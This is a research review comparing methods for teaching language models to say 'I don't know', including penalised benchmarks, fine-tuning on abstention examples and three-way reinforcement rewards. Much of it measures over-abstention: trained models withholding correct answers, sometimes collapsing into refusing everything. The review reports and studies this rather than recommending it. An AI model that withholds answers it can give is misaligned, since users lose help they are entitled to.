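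Zong and colleagues subtract the share of right answers withheld from the share of wrong answers withheld. For GPT-5 mini, this difference rose from .21 to .38 when they added the reward, and to .44 when they added the principles. They conclude that abstention became better targeted. The withholding ratio fell at the same time. Both measures depend on the criterion, which is the confidence required to answer, as well as on judgement. In Koriat and Goldsmith's simulation, a perfectly calibrated person's judgement stays the same, but the difference is .32 at a criterion of 0.2, .50 at 0.5 and .32 again at 0.8.

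Higham's signal-detection method is more suitable because it separates how well a model chooses which answers to withhold from how strict its criterion is. With the payoffs in the table, the distance between GPT-5 mini's confidence curves for right and wrong answers was 1.23 without the principles and 1.22 with them, so the principles seem only to have made the model more cautious. Across all eight payoff combinations tested, the average distance was 1.2 without the principles and 1.4 with them. The principles may therefore slightly improve the choice of what to withhold, but much of their effect is to make the criterion stricter.

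### Do models follow the size of the penalty?

A model that used the announced payoffs would change its criterion whenever they changed. If a right answer gains 1 point, an error loses b and "I don't know" gains c, the best criterion is (b + c)/(1 + b). Zong and colleagues varied b and c without the five principles:

| Points for an error | Points for "I don't know" | Best criterion | GPT-5 mini: abstained | GPT-5 mini: accuracy | GPT-4o mini: abstained |
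|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None offered | 0 | 12% | 50% | 30% |
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 23% | 55% | 39% |
| 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 24% | 55% | 35% |
| 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 27% | 56% | 37% |
| 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 26% | 57% | 39% |
| −1 | None offered | 0.5 | 15% | 51% | 32% |
| −1 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 31% | 58% | 38% |
| −1 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 31% | 58% | 38% |
| −1 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 32% | 58% | 38% |
| −1 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 35% | 60% | 39% |

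Both models abstained more when the prompt offered any reward for abstaining, but the size of the reward made little difference. With no penalty for errors, raising the best criterion from 0.2 to 0.8 increased GPT-5 mini's abstentions by only 3 percentage points and did not change GPT-4o mini's. In the last row, answering was worthwhile only with at least a 90% chance of being right, yet 40% of GPT-5 mini's answers were wrong.

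GPT-5 mini did not abstain enough even when the payoffs were extreme. When the penalty for an error rose from 1 point to 100, with abstaining worth 0.4 points, its abstention rate stayed at 31%. When "I don't know" earned 40 points and a right answer only 1, the model should never have answered, but it answered about 43% of the questions. With the full prompt and the standard payoffs, it earned about 4,800 points on PopQA, fewer than the 5,700 it would have earned by saying "I don't know" to every question.

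Larger models react more to these instructions and scoring rules. Kalai and colleagues gave their four models thresholds of 0, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9, and abstention rose with the threshold in all cases but one. However, all four models still abstained too little at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9, where the penalties for a wrong answer were 3 and 9. Their scores there were negative, which means that fewer than 75% and 90% of their answers, respectively, were correct.

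The students in Koriat and Goldsmith's experiment also adjusted their criterion too little. But a tenfold penalty did make them more careful, while a hundredfold penalty made no difference to GPT-5 mini. Announcing a penalty to that model works more like a general request for caution than like a scoring rule.

### Scores of current models

Some public tests now penalise errors. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, run by a company that compares AI models, asks factual questions about business, law, health, science, software and the humanities. It reports three figures:

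- Accuracy is the share of all questions answered correctly, which is quantity in the sense used here.
- The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so it runs from −100 to 100. An abstention scores zero.
- The hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not get right.

The net score applies a penalty of 1, so a model maximises it by answering whenever it is more than 50% sure.

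In December 2026 Claude Fable 5.2, at its highest setting, led on both accuracy (79%) and net score (67). These figures imply that it answered about 12% of questions wrong and abstained or answered partially on the other 9%. Its hallucination rate, the share of wrong answers among the questions it did not get right, was therefore about 57%. Two versions of Google's Gemini 4, Carbon and Argon, had the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%, but neither was among the top three on the other measures.

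A model that always abstains has a hallucination rate of zero, so a low rate alone is not much of an achievement. The third lowest rate, 8%, came from LFM3-1.7B, which has only 1.7 billion parameters, judging by its name.

Models have improved quickly on the net score. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the test in November 2025, only four of 40 models scored above zero, and the leader, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 13, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. The gain from 13 to 67 understates the progress because the company has since made the test harder by removing questions that had become too easy.

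Penalising errors can also change the ranking of the strongest models. In the previous version of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 67%, but OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led the penalised index by 44 points to 43. Claude Fable 5.1 must have answered about 24% of the questions wrongly, while GPT-6 Astra, whose accuracy was at most 65%, answered at most 21% wrongly.

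The one-point lead is tiny and depends on the penalty. If the penalty had been 3 points per error, the same answers would have scored about −5 for Claude Fable 5.1 and at least 2 for GPT-6 Astra. With no penalty, Claude Fable 5.1 would have led by at least 2 points.

### Objections to penalised scoring

Whoever sets a penalty has to judge how bad an error is. An invented meaning for an acronym does little harm, while an invented weight limit for a lift could kill someone. Kalai and colleagues accept that a test cannot match the penalty to every use, but they argue that a stated threshold is fair even if it is arbitrary or random, because a good model can adapt to it. One model could then be best at every threshold. If the threshold is hidden, whether a cautious or a bold model scores higher depends on the penalty.

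This reply assumes that models can adapt. GPT-5 mini barely responded to the payoffs, which suggests that many models cannot yet adapt from instructions alone, though that is also a reason to test whether they can.

Handling users' questions is harder because users almost never state a threshold. Kalai and colleagues concede that tests without a stated rule are closer to real use in this respect. A model could learn to abstain when a question mentions penalties and guess otherwise. Kalai and colleagues suggest that tests without stated rules could also measure whether a model can judge from context how serious an error would be, but they say that assessing different harms is difficult.

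It is also unclear how often users want a model to abstain. WildBench's scale scores an unhelpful reply below a partly fabricated one, and some users may have the same preference, especially if they can check the answer. OpenAI's published guidelines for its models rank a right answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one, without specifying by how much. Kalai and colleagues did not measure users' preferences, but one of their example rules has no penalty for wrong answers, so users who want a guess can ask for one.

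One alternative is to let models answer every question and measure how well their stated confidence matches their accuracy. Humanity's Last Exam, a difficult test covering many academic fields, reports this mismatch as calibration error. Kalai and colleagues object that a model that is always wrong would be perfectly calibrated if it always stated 0% confidence. They add that some users ignore warnings of low confidence, so withholding the answer may be safer.

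Kalai and colleagues disagree with those who expect the problem to disappear as models learn more and search the web. They argue that accuracy will never reach 100%, because some questions have no answer that anyone can find. Whenever a search fails, a test that doesn't penalize wrong answers still rewards a guess.

Grading every reply as right, wrong or "don't know" also ignores hedged and less precise answers, a limitation noted in both the 2025 and 2026 papers. If the grader requires a date for the question about Kalai's birthday, "sometime in autumn" earns nothing and may lose points. Penalised scoring could therefore teach models to withhold the partial answers that witnesses use to stay accurate when their memory is incomplete.

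## Training on examples of "I don't know"

A developer can also teach a model to abstain by fine-tuning it on examples of "I don't know" answers. Models differ in which questions they can answer, so the developer first has to find out which ones this model can answer.

### From questions to training examples

The usual procedure has five steps:

1. Put a large set of questions to the model, often ten times each.
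2. Compare its answers with the truth.
3. Label a question "known" if the share of right answers reaches a cut-off, and "unknown" if it doesn't.
4. Write a target for each question: a right answer if it is known, and "I don't know" or an expression of doubt if it is unknown.
5. Fine-tune the model on these pairs, which makes the targets more likely.

Suppose a developer does this with four questions. The numbers are invented:

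| Question | Right answers in ten attempts | Cut-off 0.1 | Cut-off 0.5 | Cut-off 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of France | 10 | Known | Known | Known |
| Year the Eiffel Tower opened | 7 | Known | Known | Unknown |
| Number of steps in the tower | 3 | Known | Unknown | Unknown |
| Birthday of one of its riveters | 0 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

If the trained model followed these labels exactly and otherwise answered as before, the cut-off would have the following effects:

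| Cut-off | Accuracy | Quantity | Wrong answers withheld | Right answers withheld | Withholding ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (forced report) | 50% | 50% | – | – | – |
| 0.1 | 67% | 50% | 50% | 0% | – |
| 0.5 | 85% | 42.5% | 85% | 15% | 5.7 |
| 1.0 | 100% | 25% | 100% | 50% | 2.0 |

The cut-off acts as the report criterion, but the developer sets it during training, before knowing what a user will ask or how much an error would matter.

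This procedure labels a question unknown even if the model gives the same false answer ten times, whereas a measure of agreement among samples would treat the question as known. The model can apply what it learns from these labels to new questions only if something inside it distinguishes such repeated mistakes from knowledge.

### The first two methods

In *R-Tuning*, Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023) asked the model each training question only once. This makes the labels noisy, since the question about the tower's steps would count as known three times in ten. They kept the true answer as the target for every question and added "I am sure" if the model had been right or "I am unsure" if it had been wrong. In a variant, they replaced the answers to unknown questions with phrases such as "It is not known".

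The 7-billion-parameter model trained with the main method declined to answer at least 95% of questions that have no answer. With ordinary fine-tuning on true answers instead, the same model declined 18% to 35%, even though the prompt allowed it to decline. These tests contained only unanswerable questions, so a model that declined everything would have scored 100%.

The variant gives a better idea of the training's downside, because Zhang and colleagues also report how the original model did on the questions that the trained model answered. The table shows which of the original model's answers the training would have withheld, calculated from these figures for a 13-billion-parameter model. ParaRel is a set of short factual questions, and MMLU is a set of four-option exam questions in 57 subjects.

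| Test | Questions answered | Accuracy | Wrong answers withheld | Right answers withheld | Withholding ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ParaRel, topics used in training | 44% | 87% | 84% | 17% | 5.0 |
| ParaRel, other topics | 30% | 76% | 86% | 40% | 2.2 |
| MMLU, subjects used in training | 43% | 57% | 68% | 43% | 1.6 |
| MMLU, other subjects | 48% | 67% | 65% | 37% | 1.8 |

The first row looks less favourable compared with ordinary fine-tuning, which raised the share of ParaRel questions the model got right from 42% to 67%. The model trained to abstain got 38% right. The same training could therefore have taught the model to answer many of the questions labelled unknown. On MMLU, some of the right answers the model withheld were probably lucky guesses.

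Yang, Chern and colleagues, in *Alignment for Honesty*, presented at a conference in 2024, sampled ten answers per question and used a cut-off of 0.1. They trained models on 8,000 questions from TriviaQA, a large set of trivia questions. Half were questions the model had answered correctly in a single attempt and half were not. They defined two scores by comparing the model before and after training:

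- The prudence score measures how well a model admits ignorance. It covers questions that the model answers correctly neither before nor after training, and is the share of these on which the trained model abstains.
- The over-conservativeness score measures excessive caution. It is the share of the questions the original model answered correctly on which the trained model abstains.

These scores are roughly the share of wrong answers withheld and the share of right answers withheld, so dividing the first by the second gives an approximate withholding ratio. The over-conservativeness score in the survey by Wen and colleagues is cruder. The table gives results for a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on new TriviaQA questions.

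| Method | Prudence | Over-conservativeness | Approximate withholding ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction only | 34% | 12.5% | 2.7 |
| Trained with plain "I don't know" targets | 48% | 9.9% | 4.8 |
| Same, with confidence stated as a percentage | 61% | 12.4% | 4.9 |
| Same, with confidence stated in words | 59% | 10.7% | 5.5 |
| Trained on all ten attempts, with "I don't know" replacing each wrong one | 68% | 15.9% | 4.3 |

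Plain training led the model to withhold more wrong answers and fewer right ones than the instruction did. Greater caution alone could not achieve both. The gains from stating confidence suggest that sorting questions into just known and unknown discards useful information. A model learns more if the examples distinguish questions it gets right nine times in ten from those it gets right two times in ten.

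### Why trained models withhold right answers

A strict cut-off withholds some right answers by design, but training can also suppress answers that meet the cut-off. In *Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?* (2024), Cheng, Sun and colleagues used a cut-off of 1.0 with a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. Before training, the model got 45% of the TriviaQA test questions right in all ten attempts. After training, it answered 29% of all questions correctly and 6% wrongly, and abstained on the rest. The abstentions included 43% of the questions it had previously gotten right in all ten attempts.

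Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2024) give two explanations in *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice*. One is that questions the model represents in nearly the same way can receive opposite labels. If the model can correctly state one tennis champion's birthplace but not another's, it may learn from the two examples to answer "I don't know" to questions about tennis players' birthplaces.

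The other explanation is that labels go out of date during training. Zhu, Ma and colleagues briefly fine-tuned a Llama 3 model on MMLU questions it already answered well. Among the questions where the model had given the right option less than a 50% probability before this training, that probability rose for 69%, although many of the increases may have been too small for the model to count as knowing the answer. A developer who labels every question at the start will teach the model to decline some that it has since become able to answer.

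Labels also don't transfer well between models. When Cheng and colleagues trained Llama on labels made for Mistral, it abstained on 61% of the questions it had gotten right every time. With labels made for Baichuan 2, it abstained on 81%. But both sets also contained more "I don't know" targets, so we can't tell how much of the effect came from the mismatched labels and how much from the extra "I don't know" targets. If a model answers with the help of a search system, the right label depends on the retrieved passages too. *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025) therefore describes training examples that include both helpful and unhelpful passages.

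A model may also learn to abstain in response to the form of a question. The TriviaQA training by Yang and colleagues had little effect on MMLU, where the model trained on all ten attempts withheld only 4% of its right answers. After they added 284 MMLU questions to the 8,000 training questions, that model withheld 45% of its right answers and its prudence score rose from 10% to 79%, a withholding ratio of about 1.8. The model that stated its confidence in words changed much less, from withholding 1% of its right answers to 5%.

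The wording of the prompt can matter as much. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) told the model in half of the training prompts to say "I don't know" to unanswerable questions. Without that instruction in the test prompts, the model no longer handled any unanswerable question correctly.

Training a model to refuse harmful requests can also interfere. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) reports that models gave substantially fewer correct answers when they learned to refuse harmful requests first and to abstain second. The reverse order preserved their knowledge.

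### Choosing better examples

Zhu, Ma and colleagues tried to avoid both conflicts by discarding examples. Their method, CRaFT, runs a trial round of training and drops the unknown questions that the model gets better at. It then keeps the known questions with the most certain answers and the unknown questions with the least certain answers.

*GRAIT* (Zhu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, estimates how training on each unknown question would change the model's other answers. It favours examples that promote abstention more on unknown questions than on known ones. The table compares these methods on MMLU, using an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. Its last four columns are calculated from the published rates, and the final column is Higham's measure of resolution, the distance between the confidence curves for right and wrong answers.

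| Method | Right | Wrong | Wrong answers withheld | Right answers withheld | Withholding ratio | Distance between curves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 66.8% | 33.1% | – | – | – | – |
| Instruction only | 50.0% | 17.0% | 49% | 25% | 1.9 | 0.6 |
| R-Tuning | 63.9% | 21.6% | 35% | 4% | 8.0 | 1.3 |
| CRaFT | 53.3% | 9.6% | 71% | 20% | 3.5 | 1.4 |
| GRAIT | 50.4% | 6.9% | 79% | 25% | 3.2 | 1.5 |

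All three kinds of training were much more selective than the instruction. GRAIT withheld the same share of right answers as the instruction but removed far more errors. Both teams present their methods as remedies for over-abstention, but here these methods withheld five to six times as many right answers as R-Tuning. They were slightly more selective than R-Tuning, but they also withheld many more answers overall.

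The results on TriviaQA were worse. In the *GRAIT* experiments, R-Tuning reduced right and wrong answers by about 15% each compared with the model before fine-tuning. Much of the loss of right answers came from fine-tuning making the model less accurate, not from abstention, since ordinary fine-tuning also lowered right answers from 67% to 60%. Compared with the ordinarily fine-tuned model, R-Tuning gave 6% fewer right answers and 29% fewer wrong ones, so its abstentions were more selective than the first comparison suggests.

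Zhu, Jiang and colleagues doubt that any choice of training examples can eliminate over-abstention, where a model says "I don't know" to questions it can answer. Examples that made the model abstain more on questions it couldn't answer also tended to make it abstain more on questions it could, with a correlation of .89.

One way to avoid this is to leave the answering model unchanged and train a separate checker. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) collected 8,000 answers from the model Qwen3-14B and trained a second copy to predict which were right. The system showed only answers that the checker rated above a confidence threshold. On TriviaQA, it answered 31% of questions with a 14.5% error rate, while a filter based on the original model's judgement answered 20% with a 23% error rate. Quantity, the share of all questions answered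 correctly, therefore rose from about 16% to 26% while accuracy also improved, which requires better resolution. On a second set of questions, however, the checker scored worse than a system that always abstained.

### What the other examples teach

Examples with ordinary answers also affect whether a model abstains. If they contain facts the model doesn't know, they teach it to give plausible details without knowing whether they are true. Yang and colleagues saw signs of this in a comparison model they fine-tuned only on true answers, about a quarter of which it probably didn't know. On 1,000 easy questions the original model had answered correctly, this model got 88% right, while the model trained with plain "I don't know" targets got 96%.

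In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) applied the same idea to long answers. They split each training answer into separate claims and tested whether the model could recall each one, using five questions with two attempts at each. A stronger model then rewrote the answer without the claims that failed this test, or replaced it with a refusal if too little remained.

In another experiment, they kept the training data at 302 refusals and 1,777 ordinary answers, and varied only the share of known claims among the factual claims in those answers. They then asked the trained 4-billion-parameter models for biographies of 500 people and checked the claims against Wikipedia. The number of unsupported claims is calculated from the published percentages.

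| Known claims in the training answers | Biographies refused | Supported claims | Unsupported claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 214 | 2,679 | about 2,500 |
| 50% | 13 | 4,268 | about 6,500 |
| 0% | 4 | 3,680 | about 5,700 |

After training on the same 302 refusals, one model declined to write 43% of the biographies and another fewer than 3%. Raising the share of known claims in the training examples from half to all removed 62% of the unsupported claims, but also 37% of the supported ones. The answers also differed somewhat in length, which the researchers did not control for.

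The full rewriting method had a similar drawback on short questions. In three tests with equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions, it raised abstention on unanswerable ones from 44–57% to 64–79%. The published scores imply that abstention on answerable questions roughly doubled in each test, from 12% to 23%, 12% to 27% and 24% to 47%.

### Balanced practice for children and models

Gee and colleagues no longer detected a loss of correct answers once children's practice included questions they could answer. The equivalent for a model would be to change only the share of "I don't know" examples in its training data.

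Cheng and colleagues come closest to testing how the share of unknown questions in the training data affects a model. As they raised the cut-off for counting a question as known, that share grew, and the models abstained more and gave fewer right answers. But the cut-off also changes which questions count as unknown, so the larger share may not explain the whole effect.

Comparing separate studies suggests that the share of unknown questions in the training data alone predicts little about how many right answers a model will withhold. The R-Tuning model in the MMLU table trained on four unknown questions for every known one, yet it withheld only 4% of its right answers. Cheng and colleagues' model withheld far more, although its training mix was probably more even, since 55% of the questions in their test set were unknown. The two experiments used different models and different kinds of question.

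The choice of known questions matters too. Zhu, Jiang and colleagues kept the four-to-one mix but varied how well the model knew the answers to these questions. When the training examples used the questions it knew best, the model withheld 79% of its wrong answers on MMLU and 25% of its right ones. When they used questions it barely knew, it withheld 24% of its wrong answers and 4% of its right ones. Easy examples may teach a model to answer only when it is very sure. This could also be relevant to children, since Jost's practice included two very easy questions and the trained children still lost many correct answers.

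Giving a child practice at saying "I don't know" is only partly comparable to training a model to say it. An interviewer doesn't know what a child remembers, so the practice questions have to be ones that every child can answer or that no child could, such as the colour of a pet dinosaur. These questions teach the child a rule about how to respond. A developer can choose thousands of questions near the limit of what a particular model knows, but training on them also changes what the model knows.

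A finding of "no loss" of right answers also means something different in the two fields, because the studies differ in size. Yang and colleagues tested their models on nearly 10,000 questions, enough to measure a 10% loss. A study with about 40 children per group could easily miss a loss of that size.

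## Training with rewards for abstaining

With reinforcement learning, developers reward the responses the model writes during training, so they don't have to label questions as known or unknown beforehand. Whether the model learns to abstain depends on the reward it gets for "I don't know".

### Three rewards and the criterion they imply

The usual reward treats an abstention as a wrong answer, so it encourages guessing, as most tests do.

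A three-way reward gives +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and r for abstaining. If the model's answer has probability p of being right, answering earns p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1, on average. This is more than r whenever p is greater than (1 + r)/2, which is the earlier criterion formula with equal gains and losses. The developer therefore sets the report criterion by choosing r:

| Reward for abstaining (r) | Answer when the chance of being right is above |
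|---|---|
| −1 (same as a wrong answer) | 0% |
| −0.5 | 25% |
| 0 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 75% |

A scoring rule in a prompt works only if the model can apply it. During training, the model does not need to see the rule, because the rewards change how it responds.

### One update, step by step

Most of the experiments below use group-relative training, in which the model answers the same question several times to produce a group of responses. A response's advantage is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training then makes responses with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely.

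Suppose a model responds to a question eight times, with two right answers, three wrong ones and three abstentions. With r = 0, the average reward is (2 − 3)/8 = −0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.78. A right answer then has an advantage of (1 + 0.125)/0.78, or 1.44. The table also shows the advantages if abstentions earned −1, like wrong answers:

| Response | Number | Advantage, three-way reward | Advantage, right-or-wrong reward |
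|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 2 | 1.44 | 1.73 |
| Wrong | 3 | −1.12 | −0.58 |
| Abstained | 3 | 0.16 | −0.58 |

The three-way reward makes abstaining slightly more likely on this question because the model was wrong more often than right. If it had given three right answers and two wrong ones, the advantage of abstaining would be −0.16, and training would discourage it.

If all eight responses are abstentions, every reward equals the average and every advantage is zero. The model then learns nothing from the group, even if it could have answered the question correctly. It also learns nothing from a group of eight wrong answers, so a model that never abstains cannot learn to abstain this way.

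### TruthRL

*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025; ICML 2026) tested the three-way reward with r = 0, mainly on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. The researchers trained the models on CRAG, a set of factual questions with accompanying web pages. They tested them on CRAG, NaturalQuestions (NQ), and two sets whose questions require combining several facts, HotpotQA and MuSiQue. The models answered with and without retrieved documents, and another language model marked the answers.

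The table shows Llama's results on CRAG with documents. The abstention rates are calculated from the other two columns.

| Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, instruction only | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
| Fine-tuning on true answers | 50.7% | 49.3% | 0% |
| Fine-tuning on the model's own successful reasoning and abstentions | 45.1% | 48.8% | 6.1% |
| R-Tuning | 48.4% | 33.1% | 18.5% |
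| Reinforcement learning from human feedback | 52.7% | 39.7% | 7.6% |
| Reinforcement learning from feedback on the model's knowledge | 49.5% | 30.6% | 19.9% |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| Three-way reward | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |

Training with the three-way reward cut the untrained model's wrong answers by more than half and increased its right ones. But training with the right-or-wrong reward produced even more right answers, so abstaining still meant losing some. Since the model trained with the right-or-wrong reward almost never abstained, its results can stand in for forced report. Compared with that model, the three-way model withheld 51% of wrong answers and 6% of right ones, a withholding ratio of about 8.

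The same calculation for questions without documents, where the models had to rely on what they had learned, gives less favourable results:

| Model | Test | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Wrong answers withheld | Right answers withheld | Withholding ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | CRAG | 38.7% | 16.3% | 45.0% | 72% | 10% | 7.5 |
| Llama | NQ | 43.8% | 30.9% | 25.3% | 41% | 8% | 5.4 |
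| Llama | HotpotQA | 33.2% | 18.9% | 47.9% | 68% | 17% | 3.9 |
| Llama | MuSiQue | 8.2% | 16.0% | 75.8% | 81% | 50% | 1.6 |
| Qwen | CRAG | 24.9% | 8.7% | 66.4% | 87% | 29% | 2.9 |
| Qwen | NQ | 23.5% | 25.0% | 51.5% | 63% | 26% | 2.4 |
| Qwen | HotpotQA | 22.5% | 12.7% | 64.8% | 81% | 34% | 2.4 |
| Qwen | MuSiQue | 3.6% | 5.3% | 91.1% | 94% | 73% | 1.3 |

These ratios are approximate because the two kinds of training produce different models, which may not know the same things. The three-way model may never have learned to give some of the right answers counted as withheld.

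Wei and colleagues conclude that their method makes a model better at recognizing what it knows. Part of their evidence comes from a set of difficult CRAG questions, on which the three-way model abstained 84.5% of the time and answered wrongly 15.5% of the time. However, almost no method answered these questions correctly, so a model that abstained on everything would have done even better.

Their experiment with different abstention rewards is more informative. The last column uses Higham's signal-detection measure of resolution, with the right-or-wrong model again standing in for forced report:

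| Reward for abstaining | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Withholding ratio | Distance between confidence curves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% | 7.4 | 1.2 |
| 0 | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% | 8.3 | 1.6 |
| 0.5 | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% | 3.7 | 1.2 |

Raising the reward from the lowest value to the highest doubled the abstention rate without improving resolution, so the reward mainly set the criterion. The middle value did somewhat better than either, but this is a single comparison. It is unknown whether training improved on the original model's resolution, because checking this would require the original model's forced answers.

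How answers are marked also matters. When Wei and colleagues used a simple rule-based check instead of a language model to mark answers, the trained model abstained on about 96% of questions and got essentially none right. A rule-based check can reject right answers that are worded differently from the reference, so the model may have been rewarded less often for answering than it should have been.

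### Varying the reward

In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) varied r more widely with two smaller models, Qwen3 4B and Granite 3.3 2B. The questions came from medical entrance exams and had four options plus "I Don't Know".

| Reward for abstaining | Best criterion | Qwen: right | Qwen: wrong | Qwen: abstained | Granite: right | Granite: wrong | Granite: abstained |
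|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, no option to abstain | – | 67.5% | 32.5% | – | 46.8% | 53.2% | – |
| Untrained, with the option | – | 65.4% | 27.3% | 7.3% | 44.8% | 48.6% | 6.6% |
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 60.6% | 39.3% | 0% | 49.1% | 50.8% | 0% |
| −0.25 | 0.375 | 60.0% | 33.3% | 6.5% | 46.4% | 46.4% | 7% |
| 0 | 0.5 | 55.7% | 27.0% | 16% | 15% | 6% | 78% |
| 0.3 | 0.65 | 48.0% | 10.3% | 41% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

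GPT-5 mini barely reacted when prompts announced different payoffs, but training on different payoffs changed both of these models considerably. Granite reacted too strongly, going from answering nearly everything to answering nothing after a fairly small rise in the best criterion, from 0.375 to 0.65.

Measured against the untrained model under forced report, Qwen trained at r = 0.3 withheld 68% of its wrong answers and 29% of its right ones, a withholding ratio of 2.4. Measured against the version trained at r = −0.5, which never abstained, the ratio is 3.5. The test set had only about 100 questions, so each percentage has a margin of error of up to 10 points, which is too imprecise to show whether Qwen became better at choosing which answers to withhold. Granite's ratio at r = 0 was about 1.3, so its abstentions were close to indiscriminate.

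The method failed in a different way on open-ended mathematics problems. Granite almost never answered "I don't know" to these before training, so there were hardly any abstentions to reward. After training with r = −0.25, it never abstained, though the share of problems it got right rose from 50% to 66%.

Jha and colleagues then fine-tuned Granite on examples in which they had replaced a random 30% of the answers with "I don't know", and followed this with reinforcement learning. The resulting model abstained on 39% of the mathematics problems, answered 35% correctly and answered 26% incorrectly. It gave 48% fewer wrong answers and 29% fewer right ones than the untrained model under forced report, and 24% fewer wrong answers and 47% fewer right ones than the model trained only with reinforcement learning. The random examples taught it to abstain, but probably also prevented much of the improvement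 in mathematics.

### Why a model can stop answering altogether

Granite's failure to answer any question is an example of a wider problem. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) explain how a reward that favours selective answering can produce a model that never answers, in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*. They study rewards of +1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −λ for a wrong answer, where λ is the penalty.

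One of their simulations has two kinds of question in equal numbers, which the model would get right 90% and 20% of the time, and a penalty of 4.5. The best criterion is 4.5/5.5, or about 0.82, so the model should answer only the easy questions:

| Behaviour | Average reward per question |
|---|---|
| Answer everything | −1.475 |
| Answer nothing | 0 |
| Answer only the easy questions | 0.225 |

A model that starts out answering every question can improve quickly by answering fewer. If the same internal mechanism decides whether to answer easy and hard questions, training the model to stop answering hard ones also makes it answer fewer easy ones.

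The model could still recover if training then encouraged it to answer the easy questions, but the training signal weakens as answers become rare. Let a be the model's probability of answering and m the average reward for answering, so the expected reward is am. Training adjusts an internal score that determines a. A small change in this score changes a in proportion to a(1 − a), so the training signal is proportional to a(1 − a)m. The factor a(1 − a) is 0.25 when the model answers half the time, but only about 0.001 when it answers one question in a thousand.

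Developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the original model. Che and colleagues prove that the penalty's pull back towards answering contains the same factor, a(1 − a), so it fades along with the reward signal. Meanwhile, the average reward rises from a negative number towards zero, so a developer watching the reward would see steady improvement.

The researchers confirmed this with Qwen2.5 1.5B on a mixture of easy and hard factual questions. They tracked 500 questions that the model could answer reliably and that were not used in training. Within ten updates, the model's median probability of attempting to answer them fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less in all three runs. When forced to answer, it was still right 94–97% of the time, so the drop came from abstaining rather than from lost knowledge. When the researchers removed the reward signal from only the hard questions,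 the median stayed at 1.000.

A 7-billion-parameter version stopped answering just as fast but started again after more than 6,000 updates. This was a single run, and few developers would wait that long.

Group-relative training adds another distortion when answers are rare. Suppose seven of eight responses abstain and one answers wrongly. Dividing by the standard deviation gives the wrong answer an advantage of −2.65, whether the penalty is 1 or 9. A right answer in its place would have an advantage of +2.65. The model is therefore trained as if right and wrong answers counted equally, which sets its criterion for answering at 0.5, even if the developer chose a penalty of 9 to set it at 0.9.

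According to Che and colleagues, collapse requires that answering everything loses points on average. This may explain why the models in *TruthRL* kept answering. With documents, the untrained Llama got more CRAG questions right than wrong, and the penalty for a wrong answer was only 1. *KARL* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used the same reward to train Llama on NQ without documents. The untrained model got 39% right and 55% wrong. When each update covered 64 questions, the model soon abstained on everything. With larger batches, it gave fewer right answers early in training but kept answering.

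### Two ways to prevent the collapse

*KARL* changes the reward according to what the model seems to know at that point in training. If any of a group of responses to a question is right, the question counts as solvable, and both wrong answers and abstentions earn −1. If none is right, abstaining earns +1. In the first of two training stages, half of the questions use an ordinary right-or-wrong reward so that the model learns to answer before it learns to abstain.

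This reward also implies a lower criterion for answering than the three-way reward with r = 0, which sets it at 50%. If a model makes eight attempts and seven of them are answers, each with probability p of being right, abstaining on the other attempt is rewarded only when all seven answers are wrong. This has probability (1 − p)⁷. Answering earns more on average when p is greater than (1 − p)⁷, which is true when p is above about 20%.

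The table compares the methods on NQ. The last four columns are calculated from the published rates, using the right-or-wrong model as forced report.

| Model | Reward | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Wrong answers withheld | Right answers withheld | Withholding ratio | Distance between curves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Right or wrong | 56.3% | 43.7% | 0% | – | – | – | – |
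| | Three-way | 34.9% | 11.5% | 53.6% | 74% | 38% | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| | KARL | 42.7% | 16.7% | 40.6% | 62% | 24% | 2.6 | 1.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Right or wrong | 37.0% | 63.0% | 0% | – | – | – | – |
| | Three-way | 11.9% | 5.1% | 83.0% | 92% | 68% | 1.4 | 0.9 |
| | KARL | 26.3% | 24.2% | 49.5% | 62% | 29% | 2.1 | 0.9 |

KARL preserved many more right answers than the three-way reward but also allowed more wrong ones. The distance between the confidence curves was about the same for both, which suggests that KARL mostly moved the criterion for answering. This can still be worthwhile if the three-way reward has made a model too cautious.

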